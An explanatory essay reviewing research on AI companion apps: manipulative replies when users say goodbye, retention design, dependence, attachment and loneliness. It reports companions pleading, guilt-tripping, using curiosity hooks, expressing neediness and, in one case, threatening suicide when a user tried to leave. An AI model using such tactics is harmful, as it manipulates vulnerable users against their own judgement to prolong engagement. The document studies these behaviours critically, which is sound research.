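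The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, they found that more than half did so after longer conversations. De Freitas calls the goodbye a "voluntary signal" that a company earning money from engagement is tempted to exploit.

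### How six apps replied to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies from each of six apps. For each reply, they started a new conversation, let the companion reply to four messages and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read every final reply and looked for attempts to keep the user there. They found such attempts in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness.

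The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, the figure that news reports usually quote. Including Flourish brings it down to 31.2% of all 1,200 replies. The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

| Tactic | Example | Share of the five apps' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Hurt at being left | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% |
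| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 7.4% |
| Curiosity hook | An offer to show the user a selfie | 5.8% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 1.2% |

The study counts all six tactics as manipulation, but they don't all exploit a weakness or bypass the user's judgement. Friends often say "You're leaving already?" and mean only that they had a nice time. A character that claims to need the user is a much clearer case of manipulation. The 37.4% is therefore better read as the share of replies that resisted a goodbye, some of them quite mildly.

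### Whether the tactics keep people talking

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye by picking one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. A button to end the conversation appeared immediately, but participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

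The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
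| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite goodbye did. The most effective was the curiosity hook, in which Jessie wrote that she wanted to say one more thing. It added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds. The researchers describe the increase as up to 14-fold, a ratio that is large because people who received a polite goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards.

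If real users responded as the participants did, a rough estimate from these results and the audit is that the manipulative replies would add about 15 seconds to the average goodbye on the five apps. Someone who said goodbye ten times a day would stay less than three extra minutes a day. But an average can hide the occasional user who stays for another hour, and the experiment couldn't detect such users because it stopped everyone after ten minutes.

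Part of the effect may come from giving the user something to respond to, rather than from manipulation. All five tactics do this, but "Goodbye and take care" doesn't. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test a friendly reply that invited a response, such as "Have a good evening! Any plans?", so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from emotional pressure.

#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

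Participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped to explain why they sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer. This pattern fits brief retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment didn't help to explain any of these effects. Neither did guilt, perhaps because people don't feel responsible for a character they met 15 minutes earlier.

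The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after the tactic. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of the participants replied politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Much of the measured engagement therefore consisted of people trying to say goodbye again, which a company that counts messages would record as a success.

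Another experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to match the US population, compared the curiosity hook with a polite goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The hook kept people chatting by making them curious about what the companion had to say, and it worked equally well after both lengths of chat. Curiosity was about 68 on a 100-point scale among people who got the hook and about 51 among those who got the goodbye, while both groups rated how much they expected to enjoy more conversation at about 57.

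The experiments support the claim that the tactics work on average, even among people with no attachment to the companion. That is weaker than what De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, that "No one should feel like they're immune to this." The experiments also don't establish how attached users respond. Five and 15 minutes are both very short compared with a relationship of several months, in which guilt might matter much more. But someone who has heard the same hook every night for a month may have learned to ignore it.

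The participants were also strangers doing a paid task, and they said goodbye when the software told them to. Most probably wanted to finish and move on, but a few may have answered Jessie because they thought the task required it. Compared with them, a real user who has to be up at six has a stronger reason to leave, though perhaps also to stay.

#### What the tactics cost a company

Attempts to restrain users and expressions of hurt made people much more likely to want to quit the fictional app and to warn others about it. These are poor tactics for a subscription business, because they keep the user for less than a minute longer and may drive them away for good.

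The curiosity hook kept people longest and did not measurably increase their wish to quit. A company that compared replies to goodbyes by both time spent and cancellations would therefore tend to drop the pleas and keep the hook. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas suggests that hooks are especially worrying because people are bad at recognizing them as manipulative.

The evidence on whether users notice the manipulation is mixed. Participants rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than the ordinary goodbye. A newer summary of the research, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who suspect manipulation are less likely to stay because they are curious. Perhaps people recognise the hook easily when asked about it in a survey but miss it when they are wondering what the companion was going to say.

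The harm these tactics do to the company is also uncertain. Participants rated their intentions after reading two lines from a fictional app, and none had a subscription to cancel. The ordinary goodbye was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", after which participants rated their wish to quit at 46 out of 100. The curiosity hook might have looked more damaging compared with a warmer goodbye.

### Where the clingy replies come from

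The audit casts doubt on an obvious explanation for these tactics, that companies train their companions to keep users from leaving. If companies had tuned the goodbyes for this purpose, the most effective tactic should be the most common. But the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook, appeared in only 5.8% of replies, while the most common, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, was among the least effective.

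This pattern fits imitation better. Language models learn from stories and conversations in which lovers plead and sulk, and a persona prompt that describes a devoted girlfriend encourages the model to do the same. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates on those apps partly reflect the kind of character users like. "Grabs you by the arm" may even be part of a story the user wanted. Replika is harder to excuse this way because it supplies the companion itself, and nearly a third of its replies still resisted the goodbye.

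Chai had published a method for training chatbots to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Its training may have made conversations more interesting without making the chatbots clingier when users tried to leave. But the audit accessed Chai and Flourish through an automated connection for software developers, and the other four apps through ordinary accounts. If that connection supplied different characters or skipped a step the apps use to choose replies, the low figures for both may not represent what users see.

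The makers of Talkie, by contrast, penalise replies without hooks when they test new models, and Talkie had one of the highest rates of replies that resist a goodbye. This suggests a link, but two apps are too few to show whether there is a pattern. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or an accident of fine-tuning. A company could find out by giving the same character to its model before and after each stage of training and counting how often each version resisted a goodbye.

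Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but the reason is unclear. As a wellness app, it differs from the others in its characters, users and purpose, as well as in how much its maker wants to hold people's attention, and any of these differences could be the reason.

The audit's short conversations may also have missed problems that take longer to develop. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play companions to simulated users and checked for 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control. On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe when the companion replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times. The simulated users were told to provoke bad behaviour, so longer conversations also gave them more attempts, and the figures don't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe replies.

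In these tests, the unsafe share after seven replies varied widely by model, from 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. An app could therefore start putting much more or much less pressure on users to stay because its developer switched to a cheaper model, even if nobody rewrote the goodbyes.

Developers can test for this before release. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, has a model check conversations for cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, and remarks that make the user feel guilty for being away. It also counts "Come back anytime" as a hook, but gives the evaluating model a separate instruction for users who asked for a chatty friend or companion. Almost everyone who uses a companion app has asked for a companion, so developers would still have to decide which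 invitations to return are part of the service.

### Notifications, rewards and cancelling

Leaving a conversation is easier than staying away from the app. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by using each app as a new customer would, then leaving it alone for four hours and for 25 hours to see what it sent. All five apps encouraged regular visits through rewards, unprompted messages or characters that expressed worry when the user had been away.

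Linky was the most persistent, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them. It was often unclear whether a notification came from a character or from another person using the app. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on.

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some of this currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts the daily reward on its subscription screen, so anyone who collects it also sees an offer to subscribe. In Linky's slot-machine-style games, users can spend currency to draw random cards, some of them rare. Users can't spend leftover currency anywhere else, which gives them another reason to come back.

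When a user ends a chat, HiWaifu shows a pop-up that suggests similar characters. Unlike the pleading replies, the pop-up is aimed at users who have tired of one character and might like another. It may keep people in the app just as effectively, though the audit can't show whether it does.

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The Nomi character begged them not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". The Linky character asked "Why would you do that?", and the Replika character asked what was making them cancel. HiWaifu's character tried to make them feel a little guilty but then walked away, and Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, so another attempt might have produced different ones.

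A user can cancel without telling the companion, but Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu didn't make it clear how to unsubscribe. Across the five apps, the researchers recorded 100 cases in which the design restricted or skewed the user's choices. More than half presented options unequally, such as a large button to subscribe beside a tiny cross to decline. The totals depend partly on how strictly the researchers judged common sales techniques, and they disagreed about eight of the 100 cases. A badly explained cancellation process is easier to judge, because it is hard to see how it benefits the user.

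### Ending the relationship

Some people want to end the relationship altogether. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) covers the same 16 young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed about their AI partners. Seven of them had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven later went back.

In the most disturbing break-up, a woman tried to leave the Character.AI companion that had criticised her party dress, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker report only this one threat, so it is weak evidence about companions in general, but it does show that the developer's safeguards failed to stop a character from threatening suicide when a user tried to leave.

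Gentler replies can also weaken a user's resolve to leave. One woman had finished her exams and no longer felt she needed her Replika companion, but its emotional farewell made her wonder whether to keep the app. A man who wanted to quit Kindroid, another companion app, found it hard to stay away because of its characters' realism, not because of any single message. He had enjoyed how they waved and moved their mouths as they spoke.

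Most of the reasons people gave for going back, such as loneliness, had little to do with the companion's last words. One man returned after about a year and thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life. Others stopped using their companions as their circumstances improved. A woman who had turned to one after a break-up deleted the app around two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. Many lonely users would probably still return to an app that accepted every goodbye gracefully.

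Users don't always welcome a graceful goodbye, either. During a quarrel, one woman told her AI boyfriend that she was going to bed and said goodnight. It replied "Goodnight", which upset her even more, because she had wanted it to notice that she was angry. De Freitas's coders would have correctly counted this reply as free of manipulation, but she felt misunderstood. If users rate such replies poorly, training on their ratings could teach a companion to resist goodbyes even if the developer wasn't trying to prolong conversations.

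Users seem to cope better when they choose the ending and it is clearly final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities for companion users, found that such endings helped people reach closure. Those who blamed the company for a change in their companion and thought it was reversible often got stuck trying to restore the old version. The study also found that companies treat these relationships as indefinite and give no deliberate thought to how they end. When the woman with the Replika companion logged back in several years later to look up her old chats for the interviews, the companion said it had missed her and asked how she was.

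## What dependence is and how it forms

Someone who deletes a companion app and reinstalls it a month later may depend on it, or may just have missed something they enjoyed. Distinguishing dependence from reliance, habit, attachment and addiction helps to tell these cases apart.

### How dependence differs from its neighbours

Reliance means using something to meet a need. A habit is something a person does on cue without deciding each time, such as opening an app when they get into bed. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and feels distress at separation. Dependence is continued reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that no longer varies with how much they benefit. Addiction usually means severe dependence that continues despite serious harm.

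Suppose a man writes in a diary every night because it calms him, and feels uneasy if he forgets. He has a habit and relies on it to relax. But he isn't dependent, because he can skip it on holiday without much trouble and would give it up if it stopped calming him. The same goes for someone who enjoys ten minutes with a companion app before bed.

A disabled woman who needs a wheelchair would find it very hard to give up and would be distressed if it broke. She relies on it heavily, but she is not dependent in the sense used here, because she would use it less if it benefited her less, for example if she regained the ability to walk. Some people may need a companion app in a similar way, for instance to rehearse conversations they find difficult. But the benefit of a companion app is harder to check. It may relieve someone's loneliness each evening while taking up time they could have spent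 making friends.

Suppose a student decides that her nightly chats leave her tired and no longer interest her. She sets a limit and breaks it, then deletes the app and reinstalls it two days later. She finds it hard to cut back, and how much she uses the app no longer reflects how much she benefits from it, so she is dependent even if she spends only half an hour a day on it.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that clinicians have no agreed definition of chatbot addiction, so researchers borrow criteria developed for other behaviours. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, must increase to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life and resumes after attempts to quit. Some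 of these would also fit a person who relies on a diary or a wheelchair. The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder better separate harmful dependence from ordinary reliance, because they focus on impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, typically over 12 months.

Some users recognise themselves in such criteria. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who said they were 13 to 17. The teenagers described losing sleep, falling behind at school and returning to the app after trying to stop. Others stopped or cut down, often because they noticed the harm, became busier offline or disliked new restrictions in the app. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such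 as "addict", "craving" and "quit", so the posts show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Shen and colleagues found similar accounts in 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They identified three patterns, only one of which centred on a relationship with the chatbot. In the other two, people had become absorbed in role-play stories or in endless questions and answers. A person can therefore become dependent on a chatbot without being attached to it. Critics of the term "chatbot addiction" argue that there is too little evidence of real harm or impairment. These self-reports only partly address that objection, because nobody examined the people who wrote them.

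### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance by its nature rather than its amount, as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. The researchers listed 14 related behaviours from earlier research. They looked for warning signs of overreliance in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play.

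At least one of the listed behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, mostly because the list is broad. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up 62% of all instances, and people can do both without being dependent. Users said only five times that they had no need to talk to others, and the researchers recorded compulsive return once. They found harm linked to the relationship, such as distress or reduced trust in one's own judgement, in 10.5% of conversations. Just five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the listed behaviours.

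Finding only one case of compulsive return is weak evidence that it is rare. Of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a pattern of returning. A user can also return compulsively without mentioning it. Companies could detect this more easily from their records of when people open the app.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. The exceptions were compulsive return and not needing other people. Both are among the behaviours closest to dependence, but they were too rare to test properly.

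A larger share of detectors' flags would also be wrong in ordinary use than in the tests. One message in five in the tests showed the behaviour being detected, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set of conversations showed emotional dependence on the AI. If a detector caught 80% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 80% of its flags would be right in the tests, but only about 18% in the full set. Prompting a user to take a break after a single flag would therefore mostly interrupt people who show no sign of dependence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring patterns instead.

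### Wanting that separates from liking

People usually want what they like, but they can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. A gambler may feel a strong urge to play a slot machine that stopped being fun long ago. Some psychologists think that in addiction, repeated exposure strengthens the drive to seek something while the pleasure it gives stays the same or fades. A companion app user in this state would keep opening the app even though the conversations had become dull.

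Kirk and colleagues designed their UK trials to look for early signs of dependence. They needed chatbots that differed mainly in warmth, and enough time with participants to see changes in liking and wanting.

#### How the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the conversation so far as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers to push its replies in a chosen direction. If *h* is the model's list at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the steered model continues its calculation with

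*h*′ = *h* + *λv*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the push.

To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of replies to the same message, one friendly and personal, the other formal and distant. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model's behavior unchanged.

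A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can often persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be effects of flattery.

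In the main trial, 2,028 adults spent four weeks discussing either emotional topics or UK policy with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier chats. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of the five levels of warmth. About 90% of participants finished the trial. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

#### Declining appeal and rising sadness

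After every conversation, participants in the main trial rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, which measured liking. Once a week, they also rated how sad they felt that their conversations were finished, which measured wanting. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
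| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sad that conversations were finished | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm chatbots lost most of their advantage in appeal, but only about half of that loss came from people tiring of them. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people prefer warmth in the long run.

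Sadness rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect the coming loss more than a steadily growing desire. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine, but this can't explain why those with warm chatbots were sadder than those with cold ones.

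Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. With most addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually leads to stronger dependence. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models on the same behaviour, the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

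Saying that one feels sad takes no effort, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and gave them the choice of saying goodbye to the chatbot or finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took, but 44% still said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who finished at once (66 points compared with 36). But on average, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

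#### One extra case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and wanting for each participant:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In one study, 23.0% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the study treats as a signal of dependency. Warm chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed, compared with cold ones. The reported odds imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot fitted the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Most of the cases would therefore have occurred with a cold chatbot too. The effect was larger when warmth and emotional topics were combined, as they are in companion apps, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed policy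 with a cold chatbot.

The researchers counted people in the 23.0% by the direction of their trends, so the figure would include someone whose liking dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. It does not estimate how many people become dependent. If the end of the trial made people sadder, that would also have moved some of them into this group. The trial is good evidence that warmth makes the separation of wanting from liking more common. But it did not test whether people who show this separation find it hard to stop, because the researchers ended everyone's access and no participant had to try to cut down.

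#### What had no effect

Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference after a month between people with warm and cold chatbots in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or in loneliness and social connection. Giving the chatbot access to past chats made no detectable difference to these outcomes either. Participants clearly noticed this feature, rating the chatbot's memory 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without it, so a failure of the feature doesn't explain the lack of effect. Among participants without it, those with warm chatbots still rated their chatbot's memory 13 points higher than those with cold ones.

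After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group was doing slightly better and the emotional group about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed out on a small gain rather than getting worse.

That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. The two groups came from the same pool, but they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, and only one group had a daily paid task. It is also unclear why arguing about government policy would improve emotional health. The same caution applies to the finding that the odds of people saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

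#### A companion compared with word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people in each group reported whether they had continued. Forty (62%) had kept playing the games after the trial, but only 14 (22%) had kept using Replika. At the time of the follow-up, 26 were still playing and 6 were still using Replika.

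Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the companion was less habit-forming than the games. This is good evidence against the idea that most people will become dependent on a companion within a few weeks. It is also a reason for caution about the UK results, because participants there said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but nobody checked whether they did.

The comparison is weaker evidence about dependence, which is how hard people find it to stop. Many players probably continued because they liked Wordle and could have stopped easily. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a rare problem. If one user in 50 became dependent, a group of 65 would have about a 27% chance of including none. Participants used Replika because a researcher had paid them to, while people who seek out a companion may be lonelier or more drawn to romance with a chatbot.

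### Attachment to an ever-available comforter

Dependence can also grow out of relief. Someone who feels anxious at night opens the app and calms down, which makes them more likely to open it the next time they feel anxious. The same thing happens when a person turns to a friend, but friends are sometimes asleep or busy, and then the person has to call somebody else or calm down alone. Someone who uses a companion app may never have to, so their other ways of coping can weaken while the app continues to calm them.

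In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment. They stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives. In one of the studies he reviews, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below everyone they knew.

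The fourth sign counts against dependence. A child who feels secure with a parent explores more, and a user who gains confidence from a companion might similarly go out more and need it less. De Freitas acknowledges that this sign has the weakest evidence. If users sought closeness and comfort without gaining confidence elsewhere, the attachment would be much more likely to turn into dependence.

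Attachment and well-being can go together. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 users in China and found that those who were more attached reported less loneliness and greater well-being. They surveyed people only once, so the link may exist because contented people form attachments more easily. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat every strong attachment as a problem.

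Another Chinese survey suggests that dependence can come from real satisfaction. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, questioned 666 adults and found that people whose companion made them feel more free, capable and connected also reported more dependence. The measure of dependence included difficulty cutting down, distress without access and continued use despite harm. But it also included feeling understood and relying on the companion to manage emotions, so a satisfied user could score fairly high without having any trouble stopping. This overlap accounts for some of the link between satisfaction and dependence.

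#### Grief when a companion changes

The clearest signs of attachment have appeared when companies altered or withdrew a chatbot. In 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users felt their companion had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The later posts were sadder, contained more signs of poor mental health and more often described the companion as completely lost. Users who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

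Users of a general assistant reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Strong protests under the tag #keep4o led the company to temporarily restore the old model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI later announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Others credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

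Some users complained that they had lost a friend when GPT-5 arrived, while others complained only that GPT-5 reasoned poorly or performed unevenly. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which examines posts in Japanese and English, includes one from a user who had cried all morning. In the comparison that De Freitas describes, users reacted less strongly to the GPT-5 switch than to Replika's change.

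To check whether users were grieving or merely disappointed, De Freitas and his colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app, brand or game character, but to mourn the companion more. The only thing they expected to mourn more than the companion was a beloved pet. These are predictions about a loss that hadn't happened, but together with the posts they make a strong case that some users are deeply attached.

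Grief is much weaker evidence of dependence. A widow grieves for a husband who made her life better, and the wheelchair user would be upset if a company disabled her chair. In each case, the distress may mean the person has lost something valuable. The posts also come from people who cared enough to write them, so they don't show how many users weren't upset. Researchers could learn more about dependence by asking whether the grieving users had tried to cut down before the change, and how they were doing six months after it.

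### Care for a companion that seems to need the user

People also form bonds by looking after others. De Freitas argues that companions draw on this as well as on the need for comfort. A companion that appears lonely or hurt makes the user want to help. A user who then thinks about leaving would have to give up a source of comfort and abandon a character that seems to need them.

Users' accounts show how this can work. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion kept asking whether she loved him or only stayed because he met some need. She repeatedly swore that she loved him, but he wouldn't accept her answer. A young man wrote to his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He ended up asking the chatbot what was worrying it.

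Such feelings are common enough that researchers have begun to measure them. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures guilt about neglecting an AI and the wish to comfort it separately from emotional dependence. A warm chatbot may strengthen these feelings by seeming more able to suffer. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm chatbots scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought it wasn't conscious.

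De Freitas's comparison of different attachments lists pets and people as needing care too, although he calls the appeal to users' care unique to AI companions. Looking after a dog limits its owner's freedom, but many owners are better off for it. A dog really needs its walk, though, whereas developers can make a companion express need as often as they like.

If the mechanism is right, pleas to stay should work better on users who are more attached. Guilt and responsibility should also help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they get from the companion. Researchers have yet to test either prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the farewell experiments, but they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, while the woman who kept swearing her love had been with her companion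 for at least a year.

### Lost practice with people

A person can become dependent on an AI companion without craving it if talking to people becomes harder. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 6 points to someone but takes 2 points of effort, for a net value of 4. An evening with the companion is worth 3 and takes no effort. Going out has the higher net value, so she goes out. Then she stays in for a difficult winter. By spring she has lost touch with her friends and feels awkward, and going out takes 3.5 points of effort. Its net value is now 2.5, so she chooses the companion.

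She picks the better option every evening, yet she has gone from 4 points to 3. To get back to 4, she would have to accept several evenings that feel worse than staying in. Her use matches what benefits her day to day but not over the year, which makes this kind of dependence hard for the user to notice.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) makes a related argument about expectations rather than skills. People who try AI for emotional support often find it better than they expected, so they turn to it sooner the next time and to friends less. The paper argues that this can happen through routine use of ordinary assistants as well as intensive use of companion apps. Its most direct evidence is a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

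That trial offers only modest support. As Guingrich and Graziano summarise it, participants socialised slightly less by the end, and those who spent longer with the chatbot reported somewhat more emotional dependence. But the trial had no group that went without AI, so people might have socialised less that month anyway. Participants who were already becoming dependent may also have chosen to talk for longer.

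Other short studies suggest the opposite. In a five-week study of 149 people that Guingrich and Graziano also describe, those who talked to a chatbot about personal matters became more attached to it but not more dependent, and said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. In Guingrich and Graziano's own trial, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chats could have made people want more human company, or they could have left a need unmet.

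Companions might provide useful practice. In the Common Sense Media survey of US teenagers, 18% had used one to practise social interactions. Whether this helps depends on how similar the practice is to talking with people, and a companion that never gets bored or takes offence leaves out much of what makes conversation difficult. Adults are unlikely to lose social skills within a few weeks, so none of these trials can rule out a slower decline. Researchers could test for a decline by recording how people get on with strangers before they start using a companion and again a year later, and comparing them with similar people who never use one.

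## Effects on well-being and human contact

How hard a companion is to give up does not determine whether it leaves its user happier or lonelier. Studies of whether companions help people often seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different outcomes. A user's mood fifteen minutes after opening an app, for example, is weak evidence about their friendships a year later. The results also depend on who the users are and what they would have done without the app, since an evening with a chatbot may be better than an evening alone but worse than one with friends.

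It is also hard to tell from surveys how companion apps affect well-being, because lonely people are more likely to seek them out. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research finding that people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that this kind of use was associated with lower well-being.

If lonely people are more likely to use companion apps, a survey can make a helpful app look harmful. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale, everyone else scores 30, and an app lowers each user's score by 5. If 60% of the app's users started out lonely, users will average 43. If only 20% of non-users are lonely, non-users will average 36. A survey would find that users are 7 points lonelier, even though the app helped each of them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not.

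### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
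| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as did talking to a person. But that person was a stranger who was also a paid participant, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the chatbot and the stranger. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited because they failed a comprehension question, but the results were similar when those people were included.

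In a longer experiment, 676 people completed a week of either talking to a companion for 15 minutes a day or only reporting how lonely they felt. The conversations lowered loneliness by an average of 5.9 points, from 36.6 to 30.7. Over the week, loneliness fell at least as quickly among people who had no chatbot as among those who did. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt like a sign of care.

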